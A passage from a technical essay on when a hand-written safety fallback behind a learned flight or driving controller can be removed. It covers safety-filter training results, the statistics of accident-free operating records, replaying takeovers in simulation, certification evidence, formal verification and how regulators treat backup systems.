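Other researchers accept that the network will depend on the filter and make the two work well together. One reason for wanting to remove a filter is the belief that it holds the network back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

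1. A perfect filter changes only unsafe commands, so the best safe controller would pass through it untouched. Its performance is therefore available to a network that trains with the filter.
2. Whatever the network proposes, the commands that reach the machine are safe, so the network and filter together cannot outperform the best safe controller.
3. The best network for the filtered machine therefore performs exactly as well as the best safe controller, as long as the same filter stays on in use.

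The proof assumes that the filter intervenes only when a command could take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable set, and that training starts inside that set. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges on a good solution and that the machine and the reward do not change over time, so it does not cover damage such as a cracked propeller.

The theorem weakens one reason to remove the filter, but it doesn't show that the network would be safe without it. The theorem holds even if the network's own commands would always fly the aircraft into the ground, because the filter turns each of them into a safe command.

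In practice nobody has a perfect filter for a complicated machine, because exact methods for computing the recoverable set stop being practical at about six variables. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings, so they used learned approximations. One filter checked each command by simulating a learned fallback until the car had stopped, and it allowed no violations in training. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the standard methods did. Networks trained with either filter performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

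Adding a filter after training can also reduce performance. In Pizarro Bejarano's experiment, the network trained without a filter lost about 10 per cent of its score when the researchers added one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four-legged robots playing a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. The researchers trained their own network inside a learned filter to "cooperate with the filter", and it won 76.5 per cent of simulated games. Adding the same filter to four rival networks after training raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points.

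The paper's network still broke a safety rule in about one simulated game in ten. Against a human opponent, the real robot avoided violations in eight of ten games as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The paper proves that good play is still possible with filtering, but the proof assumes perfect filters, and these results show how far from perfect a learned filter can be.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report much better results on an easier task, in which a simulated humanoid walks near areas it must not enter. With a permanent learned filter, the humanoid stayed out of those areas in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 trials and scored 97 per cent as high as with an unfiltered network. A simpler filter, based on a hand-written model of the robot's motion, could be just as safe, but the humanoid then scored only 86 to 90 per cent as high as with the unfiltered network. On a separate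 driving task, the score fell by more than half if the network did not train through the filter. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

The case for removing a fallback looks strongest when it never intervenes. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to choose both a command and how long to hold it. In tests on a simulated quadcopter, the fallback never intervened, even when the researchers changed the drone's mass by 30 per cent or disturbed its thrust, so those flights would have gone the same way without it.

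Haroon and colleagues describe this as a property of the network under the tested conditions, not a guarantee. In another of their experiments, on a cart balancing a pole, the fallback overrode 0.04 per cent of decisions under normal conditions and 13.9 per cent when they reduced the mass by 30 per cent. An operator who had removed the fallback because it was almost never needed under normal conditions would not have had it when the mass changed.

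### From small simulations to working machines

These tasks are small, and the failure rates are far higher than an operator would accept. The best unfiltered CBF-RL network failed in 73 of 1,000 short runs. The delivery drone in the earlier example meets one true demand in 100,000 hours, and a change in a rate that low would not show up in a thousand runs. The experiments are more useful for showing how dependence arises than for predicting its size in a car or an aircraft. None of these studies measured whether a large network trained on varied data would depend on its fallback more or less than these small ones do.

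Training can also reinforce a learned filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly classifies a fast approach to a thin cable as safe, the network receives no penalty for proposing it. Counting corrections will not reveal the mistake, because the filter does not correct the approach. The tester needs a separate measure of safety, such as collisions in the simulator.

### A test to run before removal

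These experiments suggest a check that an operator can make before touching a real machine:

1. Freeze the exact version of the network that will fly, and run it in simulation with the fallback on.
2. Repeat the runs with the fallback off, using the same starting points, gusts and sensor noise.
3. Compare accidents and broken limits as well as completed tasks, and look at the worst runs as well as the average.
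4. Do the same under conditions outside the training, such as a heavier parcel or more traffic.
5. If possible, include a network that trained without the fallback, to separate dependence from a task that is simply hard.

If the simulator can reproduce a run exactly, the operator only has to repeat the runs in which the fallback acted, because the others will come out the same without it. Suppose the fallback acts in 300 of 10,000 simulated deliveries, and 5 of those 300 end in a crash. The operator repeats the 300 with the fallback off, and 60 crash. Removing the fallback would therefore add 55 crashes per 10,000 deliveries. The drone did not crash in the other 240 repeated runs, so the operator can also estimate how often the fallback takes over needlessly, which is hard to do from real flights.

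A bad result is a strong reason to keep the fallback, or to retrain the network with a heavier penalty and test it again. A good result is a weaker reason to remove the fallback, because it depends on how well the simulator reproduces the real machine. Hegre and colleagues suspected that their simulator was wrong about how fast the motors respond. An error like that may do little harm while the fallback can take over, but much more after the fallback is removed.

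## How much operating experience would justify removal

A simulator can reveal that a network relies on its fallback, but it is too inaccurate to confirm an accident rate of one in ten million hours. Operators who want to remove a fallback therefore tend to cite their service record. Simple statistics show that, for most machines that could kill someone, this record would have to be longer than any operator can accumulate. Hours run with the fallback switched on are also weaker evidence than hours run without it.

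### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a machine has a constant accident rate of λ per hour and its accidents are independent of one another. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without an accident is e^(−λ*n*). When λ*n* = 3, that chance is just under 5 per cent. So after *n* accident-free hours we can reject any rate above

3/*n*

with 95 per cent confidence, because a machine with a higher rate would have had less than one chance in twenty of such a clean run. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

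Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate this rule for the usual safety levels. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. The airliner target of 10⁻⁹ requires 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Even if Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had never had a total loss of control in their first 40 million hours, that record would have supported a rate no lower than 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 75 times the target.

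For the delivery drone, removing the fallback became worthwhile when the network's own accident rate fell to about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that the rate is that low takes 30 million accident-free hours with the fallback off, which a fleet of 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would need about ten years to complete. One accident during that time would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. If the network's true rate were still 10⁻⁵, a drone would probably crash within a few weeks.

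Ladkin and Littlewood also attach strict conditions to the rule. The failure rate must stay constant, future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and somebody must have detected every failure, including any that another event masked. They describe an assessment in which the developers were sure that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended, revealing a dependence that no number of operating hours with good reception would have shown.

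### Why more testing does not reach the lowest rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to directly test a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

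Extrapolating from a program's improvement as engineers fix its faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

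Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In the command-and-control system they analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and 1/70 after 130. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

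In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers found that their basic argument still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical ceiling. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the test itself, for instance whether the program that judges each run can recognise a failure.

A less demanding safety target requires much less operating experience. If one failure in 10,000 flights were acceptable, 30,000 failure-free flights without the fallback would support removing it.

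### Adding what the operator already believes

The 3/*n* rule uses only the operating record. A Bayesian analysis can also use other knowledge, by starting from a prior distribution (how likely each possible accident rate seemed beforehand) and updating it as accident-free hours accumulate. But if there are no accidents, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in detail.

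Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. It then gives the result for the least favourable of all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a company that wants to show its car is at least as safe has to support a rate of *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. In the example, the company brings two beliefs:

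- It is 90 per cent confident that the car has reached its engineering goal, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than human drivers.
- No car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at ε, since a lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the company. It puts the other 10 per cent just above *p*. A car there fails the claim, but it has a better chance than any worse car of driving a long way without killing anyone. After *n* miles without a fatality, the company's confidence in the claim is

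0.9e^(−ε*n*) / (0.9e^(−ε*n*) + 0.1e^(−*pn*)).

This reaches 95 per cent at *n* = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (*p* − ε), or about 69 million miles. The 3/*n* rule requires 275 million, so the prior belief reduces the driving needed by three quarters. But a company that starts with only 10 per cent confidence that it has met its goal needs 476 million miles, more than the 3/*n* rule requires.

One fatality in the record raises the required distance to about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable prior now places the company's 90 per cent prior confidence at the lowest fatality rate allowed, 10⁻¹⁵. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so the one that happened is strong evidence that the car's true rate is higher. However long the record without fatalities, the method also gives no support for a rate below ε, because the company claimed no prior knowledge about rates that low.

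The source of the 90 per cent confidence matters most for a removal decision. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from backing up the learned software with simple safety channels that engineers can verify by conventional means. The fallback is such a channel, so an operator who removes it loses that reason for confidence. If nothing replaces it and the confidence drops to 10 per cent, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to 476 million, and the car has to drive them without the fallback.

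Machines that work in restricted places need less operating experience. For a farm or factory vehicle, Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim.

### Widening exposure in stages

An operator who judges the network good enough may be wrong, and early on that possibility accounts for most of the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of a system with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per use. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the real figure is 10⁻³, the risk of failure on the next use is about 10⁻⁵. Proving a figure below 10⁻⁹ would make no practical difference to that risk.

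Suppose the drone's operator is 95 per cent sure that the network alone has an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but allows a 5 per cent chance that the rate is 10⁻⁴. Without the fallback, the expected rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the fallback, using the earlier figures for its failures and needless takeovers, the expected rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because the fallback would prevent most accidents if the network's rate turned out to be the higher one. Removing the fallback makes the expected rate more than thirty times as high, even though the operator is very probably right about the network.

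One response is to limit exposure while the doubt is large. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) express this familiar practice mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They ask how much more a fleet can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit, rather than estimating an accident rate for all time. They need only a probability that the design contains no fault that could ever cause an accident, and they again assume the worst about everything else.

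The answer is a multiple of the accident-free operation so far. For 95 per cent confidence that the next stage will also be free of accidents, the multiples are:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Length of the next stage, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.07 | 0.04 |

At 0.92, a fleet of constant size that has operated safely for two months can operate for another ten, which is five times its hours so far. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner. If vehicles join at a steady rate, it will operate five times its past hours in only about 1.45 times the calendar time elapsed. A sudden jump in production shortens that period further until the fleet has accumulated more operating hours.

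An operator could apply this method to removal by switching the fallback off on a few drones, counting only the hours they fly without it, and using that total to set the size of the next stage. The fallback should stay on board so that the operator can turn it back on after an accident or a near miss, which makes the method better suited to disabling a fallback than to deleting it. With a prior of 0.5, the operator could add 200 hours after 1,000 clean ones. If the total kept growing by a fifth at each stage, it would take 38 stages to reach a million hours.

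Even a prior of 0.5 may be too high, since few engineers would put the chance that a trained network has no dangerous faults as high as 50%. Bishop and colleagues also outline a version of the method that allows for a small but non-zero failure rate. With either version, a weak prior lets operation expand only slowly. The operator can use the method to work out how much risk each expansion carries, but it can't make a short operating record strong evidence.

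### What the fallback hides

The hours discussed so far were run without the fallback, but real operators nearly always have hours run with it. An accident-free record of *n* hours with the fallback on puts a limit of 3/*n* on *dq* + *sh*, the accident rate of the whole system, but not on *r*, the accident rate of the primary alone.

An accident-free record provides less evidence about the network when the fallback is more reliable. Suppose a drone fleet has flown 30 million hours with its fallback and without an accident, and the fallback fails on one true demand in a hundred. The record supports a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour for the network and fallback combined. It therefore supports a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ true demands per hour, which is a hundred times higher.

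Flights in which the fallback never acted are more useful, because the network flew the whole way by itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the takeovers. At the rates in the earlier example, a million hours would include about 1,010 takeovers, ten of which would prevent an accident. An operator who assumed that every takeover prevented an accident would overestimate the danger about a hundredfold, while one who assumed that none did would conclude that the network never needed the fallback.

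*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes what it takes to label such events. Later events usually show whether a monitor was right to let the primary continue, but a safe stop after an intervention does not prove that stopping was necessary. In the paper's invented example log, a car's monitor intervenes at two successive decisions. The first intervention, with an object 23.1 metres ahead and the car closing on it at 7.5 metres per second, is labelled "necessary". The second, at 22.4 metres and 7.3 metres per second, is labelled "needless", although the readings are nearly the same.

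A falling number of takeovers is no substitute for this work. Zhao and colleagues point out that human safety drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck. Drivers may also trust the software more as it improves and become slower to step in, so the count can fall without the car becoming safer. Complacency isn't a problem with an automatic monitor, but setting it to act later will reduce takeovers even if the network hasn't changed.

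#### Replaying takeovers in simulation

To estimate what would have happened without a takeover, the operator can load the moment before it into a simulator and let the network keep control. Because gusts and other traffic vary, the operator should run each case many times. If 30 of 100 replays end in a crash, the takeover counts as 0.3 of a true demand. The sum of these fractions divided by the hours flown is an estimate of *d*.

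Small simulator errors matter a great deal because real demands are so rare. If the simulator is slightly too pessimistic and produces a crash in 1 per cent of replays of the 1,000 needless takeovers, it adds ten false demands to the ten real ones and doubles the estimate. If it is too optimistic, it might slightly overstate the drone's control in the air and so miss half of the real demands. Missing real demands is the more dangerous error for an operator who hopes to remove the fallback.

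Replays are also least reliable after the moment of takeover, which is the part the operator most needs. From then on, the network keeps control in the replay, and the simulator has to generate what the cameras would have seen and what everybody nearby would have done. A driver might have braked to let the car in, or might not have noticed it. Salako and Muhammad cite work on public-road data that models such responses, but they warn that a reconstruction depends on its model and may not settle the question. Replays start only from takeovers that occurred, so they do not replace the earlier test for dependence.

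#### Running the fallback silently

The other way is to keep the monitor and fallback running only to record when they would have taken over, while the network stays in control. The operator then sees what actually happens in each case and needs no simulator. If the network copes in 990 of 1,000 cases and crashes in the other ten, the operator has directly measured ten true demands on the fallback and 990 needless alarms.

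Those ten crashes would actually happen, because silent running removes the fallback for as long as it lasts. A standby pilot could prevent them, but that would again hide how the flights would have ended. To limit the harm, an operator may allow silent running only over open fields or in good weather, which will make the network look better than it would over a town. Choosing flights at random from the normal schedule would avoid this bias but expose the people under those flights to the full risk.

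When the fallback runs silently, the operator should count dangerous episodes rather than individual alarms. A fallback with authority would end the episode by taking over. Without a takeover, the drone may stay in trouble for another minute and set off twenty more alarms with the same cause, or get into a situation it would never have reached with the fallback on. Because the silent fallback never controls the drone, the test can't measure how often its takeovers would have failed or how often a needless one would have caused an accident.

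#### Logs that leave out the kind of error

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, missing a danger or intervening needlessly, and some logs record that a mistake occurred but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad calculate that this omission makes no difference if the monitor has made no mistakes, but can make a large difference after just one. In one of their scenarios, a monitor makes its first mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the kind of mistake needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about 10¹³.

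A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so seeing it once is strong evidence against the monitor being good. Under weaker prior beliefs, no finite number of correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence. If the log doesn't record which kind each mistake was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds and using the lowest.

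Decisions may not be independent, since a long clean run may simply reflect a long spell of easy conditions. If an assessor allows for this, worst-case confidence rises at first as the clean run grows, but eventually falls towards zero.

### After retraining or a change of surroundings

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. For a learned controller, those periods may be short. If the drone company retrains its network every month, the count of operating hours restarts each month, and 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day give each version about 240,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a month without failures supports a failure rate of at most about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

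Even if each version has been better than the last, the next update may not be an improvement, so Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on such a trend to carry the old record forward. They do suggest that a constant accident rate might be a fair first approximation while the fallback is on, because a fallback that doesn't use machine learning may keep the overall rate low and steady even as the network changes. Once the fallback is removed, every change in the network affects the accident rate directly. An update also changes which dangerous situations arise, and Bishop and colleagues point out that a safety monitor's effectiveness can't be estimated independently of the vehicle it protects.

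Conservative Bayesian inference can give the old record partial credit. The assessor states a confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that supported the claim of human-level safety, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further clean miles needed |
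|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, although it seems likely to be at least as safe. The company had a direct 90 per cent belief that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Driving the old version further helps only up to a point, because those miles can't resolve the doubt about whether the two versions are alike. In this model, a very long record for the old version eventually increases the number of miles the new one needs.

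The same reasoning applies when the machine stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. They suppose that difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of the first period and 9 per cent of the second, and take this to justify 90 per cent confidence that the second is no more dangerous. They also assume 80 per cent confidence, for each period, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to support the claim that its failure rate in the new season is at most one in 1,000.

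They report that 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, with no credit for the old one, give a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to about 0.899, and further old scenarios add little. By their estimate, the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. The gain may be smaller, because a prior that meets all their stated conditions gives about 0.83 without the old scenarios and 0.85 with them, and there too the gain levels off.

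Another approach is to divide the record by situation, so that experience in easy conditions is not counted as evidence of safety in hard ones. *CUBICS* (2026), which also treats proof by mileage alone as infeasible, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates it as evidence comes in. A drone company might find that it had a million hours over fields in light wind but only 300 over streets in strong wind. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 hours without an accident would support only the claim that the accident rate in those conditions is below one in 100 hours.

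Removing the fallback is also a change of this kind, and a larger one than a new season. The old system is the network with its fallback, the new system is the network alone, and φ is the operator's confidence that the machine is no more dangerous without the fallback, which is what the operator is trying to establish. If φ is 50 per cent and the other figures in Zhao and colleagues' formula stay the same, the operator needs about 300 million clean miles without the fallback, on top of the 69 million with it. That is more than the 275 million that the 3/*n* rule requires from an operator with no earlier record. If φ is 10 per cent or less, the formula gives the old record no weight, and the worst-case confidence stays at zero however far the car drives.

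## What design evidence a learned controller lacks

Airbus relied more on the design of the computers than on flight hours to justify dropping the control cables. A drone operator with a short flight record would find it harder to argue from the design of a learned controller, because the usual design evidence assumes that a person wrote the controller's rules, whereas a network gets its rules from training data.

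### Four kinds of evidence

Airliner software developers in Europe and the United States work to a shared standard, called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, certification requires developers to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and to show by testing that the software meets each one. For example, if a drone must never descend faster than it can stop, a reviewer of a hand-written controller can find the line that compares the descent speed with the limit. The reviewer can also check which requirement any other line serves, and so find unwanted functions.

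The small drone network described earlier has about 3,200 adjustable numbers, and the same numbers produce its braking, turning and hovering. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret such numbers, which limits any direct link from a requirement to the implementation. Engineers can still set requirements for the network as a whole and trace each version back to its data and training run. That helps them find out why a version misbehaved, but it doesn't reveal what else the network has learned to do.

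The second kind of evidence is test coverage. For the most critical software, tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and must show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there. A network's code has almost no decisions and performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A test of the drone hovering in still air would count as covering the code that has to brake it above a roof.

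A finer measure records which units in the network are active. Suppose the drone's network uses ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. With 15 inputs to the network, the 64 units in the first layer can be on or off in up to about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Testing each combination once, at a million tests a second, would take about seven years and would check only one of the many inputs that produce it.

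Engineers of conventional controllers can also calculate stability margins, which measure how wrong their model of the system can be before the controller fails. Suppose a drone corrects its position by flying back at a speed of *k* times its position error, and its commands take effect after a delay of *T* seconds. The motion is stable as long as *kT* is less than π/2. With *k* = 2 per second, the delay could grow to 0.79 seconds before the drone swung back and forth ever more widely. If the real delay is 0.1 seconds, *k* could be nearly eight times higher.

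A network has no single *k*. Its response to a one-metre error may not be twice its response to a half-metre error, and may change with speed and tilt. Engineers can measure the response around a steady hover and calculate a margin there, but that margin doesn't apply to a drone that a gust has tipped to 40 degrees.

Finally, engineers list failure modes by asking how each part of a design could fail and working out the effect. For the stage that divides effort among the motors, they can ask what happens if its output sticks at maximum, drops to zero or arrives late. They can do the same for a network's sensors and processor. But a network can still give a bad command for some combination of inputs even when all its parts work, and checking the parts doesn't reveal that combination. For example, if every training flight carried a centred parcel, the network may overcorrect when a parcel hangs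 to one side.

### Hand-written code can be opaque too

Supporters of learned controllers reasonably reply that nobody can fully analyse a large hand-written controller either. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible paths. Two tests, one taking "yes" at every decision and the other "no", would achieve full branch coverage but leave nearly all the paths untested. Tesla's old city-driving code was far larger than that. The way Uber's software tracked the pedestrian in Tempe was flawed even though it was a design decision that an engineer could have reviewed.

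A small network may be easier to analyse than a large program because its structure is more uniform. The reply is therefore a fair objection to a rule that requires a fallback for every network but not for equally complicated hand-written code. It is a weaker argument for removing a fallback, because engineers kept the fallback simple enough for all four kinds of evidence to apply, and removing it leaves only the controller for which they don't. If anything, it is a reason to put a fallback behind complicated hand-written controllers as well, which was the original purpose of Simplex.

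### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification is the closest substitute for reading the code. It proves that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given range. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in about three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU units, takes five inputs describing the speeds and relative position of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

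Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a tool called *Reluplex* to check these networks. It proved that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It also found an input for which one network violated a different requirement, a mistake that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

Such a proof divides the inputs into cases. Suppose one unit in the drone's network computes max(0, 2*v* − *z*), where *v* is the descent speed and *z* is the height.

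1. For speeds of 3 to 4 metres per second and heights of 10 to 12 metres, 2*v* − *z* lies between −6 and −2. The unit is always off, and the tool can replace it with zero.
2. If the heights run from 7 to 12 metres, the value lies between −6 and 1. The unit may be on or off, so the tool considers each case separately.
3. Once the tool has settled every unit, the output is a simple linear formula, and the tool can check its largest and smallest values exactly.

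With 300 undecided units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a practical tool has to rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, some individual proofs took more than a day. Newer tools answer most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds, and the field's annual competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The properties tested for the larger networks are much weaker, though. For the image classifier, the tools try to prove that its answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change very slightly. An operator would rather know that a car never drives at a pedestrian, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. Useful proofs about control are therefore easiest for networks like the drone's, whose inputs are physical quantities such as height and speed.

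Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a flight computer rounds its results. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a network trained on powerful machines may behave slightly differently on limited aircraft hardware. A proof about the trained network therefore has to hold for the version that runs on the aircraft.

### The network and the machine together

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still cause a crash, because each command changes the next input. To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the equations of motion. They start with a set of possible states, work out every command the network could give and every state that could follow, and repeat. If none of these sets contains a crash, the drone is safe for the period analysed from every state in the starting set.

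Someone removing a fallback would most want this proof, since it would do for the network what the Simplex proof does for the fallback. So far the method works mainly on networks with tens or hundreds of units and over short periods. In one standard benchmark, a quadcopter described by 12 variables must reach a height of one metre, to within 6 centimetres, in five seconds. Tools have proved that its network does so.

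Proofs that cover longer periods are hard because the tools have to round each set of states outwards to keep the calculation manageable. If rounding made the set 1 per cent wider at every step, then after five seconds at 100 commands a second it would be about 145 times as wide as it should be. The tool might then report a crash that could never happen. Like the fallback's proof, the learned controller's proof holds only while the machine matches its equations, but engineers can usually give a simple fallback a larger margin for error.

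### Unfamiliar inputs and gaps in the data

If engineers can't prove that a network is safe everywhere, they can try to recognise when it is operating outside the conditions it was trained in. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm when the input differs too much. Researchers often compare detectors by how many familiar inputs they wrongly flag when set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

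A false-alarm rate of five per cent, which might be respectable in such a comparison, would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour on a drone that checks its camera ten times a second. To cause no more than one needless takeover in a thousand hours, as in the earlier example, the detector could raise only one false alarm in 36 million checks. Engineers can reduce needless takeovers by making the system wait for several alarms in a row, but it then reacts later. A network can also make a serious mistake on an input that looks entirely familiar.

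A detector that warns when the network is no longer trustworthy is a poor reason to remove the fallback. After the warning, another controller has to land the drone, so a better detector makes the fallback more useful.

A data-coverage argument is meant to show that the training and test data include the conditions the machine will meet. It usually starts from the *operational design domain*, a written description of where and how the system may operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this description as a basis for choosing data. Suppose a drone company describes each flight by six conditions, such as wind, light and parcel weight, with five levels each. That makes 15,625 combinations, and a million examples spread evenly would give 64 of each. With 12 conditions there are 244 million combinations,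 and more than 99 per cent of them would have no examples. The company could still cover every pair of conditions, since there are only 1,650 pairs of levels, but it might then miss a failure that happens only when a heavy parcel, a gust and a low battery occur together.

Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, a generalisation bound, which limits how often a network errs on new inputs drawn from the same source as its training data. One of the simplest bounds uses only the size of the network. If the drone's network stores about 3,200 numbers of 32 bits each and makes no mistakes on 10 million independent training examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on no more than 0.7 per cent of new ones. Within that limit, a controller that issues 100 commands a second could still make a mistake more than once every two seconds.

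Testing on fresh examples gives a much tighter limit. Ten million examples without a mistake limit the error rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per command, by the same rule as for accident-free hours. That still allows an error about every nine hours. Most single errors would do no harm, because the next command would correct them, but neither calculation covers runs of errors, which are the dangerous ones.

### Frozen and adapting networks

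All of this evidence applies only to one particular set of network weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and will start by approving only the first kind. A frozen network may be hard to understand, but the network in flight is the same one that engineers tested.

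A drone that adjusts its network ten times a second flies with 36,000 versions of it in an hour, and engineers have tested only the first. The drone may adapt to something misleading, such as a faulty height sensor, and fly steadily worse while its measurements show an improvement. An accident-free record is also hard to use as evidence, because every adjustment restarts the count of operating hours, as retraining does. The fallback's safety proof would cover all these versions, but without the fallback somebody would have to prove that every version the drone could reach is safe.

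Guaranteeing stability can be possible when the adaptation is narrow. Suppose the simple position controller may adjust only *k*, between 1 and 3 per second. The drone stays stable for any delay below 0.5 seconds, however *k* moves within that range. The limit for a *k* fixed at 3 would be 0.52 seconds, so letting *k* vary lowers the limit only slightly. Nobody has a comparable result for a large network that may change all its parameters.

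In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a looser approach for vehicles, which would regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes for data, testing and change control. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, notes that this would avoid reapproving each model update. Such a system might catch careless updates, but it would produce much more evidence about the company than about the network in a given car.

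### What regulators and standards accept

None of the main standards and laws requires a hand-written backup for every learned controller, but several treat one as a good way to reduce risk.

| Standard or law | Status in late 2026 | Position on a non-learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI trustworthiness proposals | Guidance published, rules still in draft | Gives credit for one, in the guidance |
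| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft | Leaves it to the existing system-safety process |
| ASTM F3269 (runtime assurance for aircraft) | Current edition dates from 2021 | Gives credit for one |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in 2024 | Treats it as one possible measure |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety and AI) | Published in 2024 | Treats it as one possible measure |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | Adopted in June 2026 | Requires a safe response to failure, by any suitable method |
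| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply | Names backup plans as an option |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to a rule about removal. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to meet all its objectives for explaining a network and assuring its training. Applicants who can't must decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. One option is to monitor the network's output, shut the network off when necessary and recover with a "traditional backup system". The decision depends on how well the applicant has met the other objectives, how critical and autonomous the system is, and any relevant service experience.

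An applicant could use the same list to argue that a backup is no longer necessary. Service experience would count, but EASA doesn't specify how much, and it would be only one of several considerations. A backup also can't compensate for a poor safety assessment.

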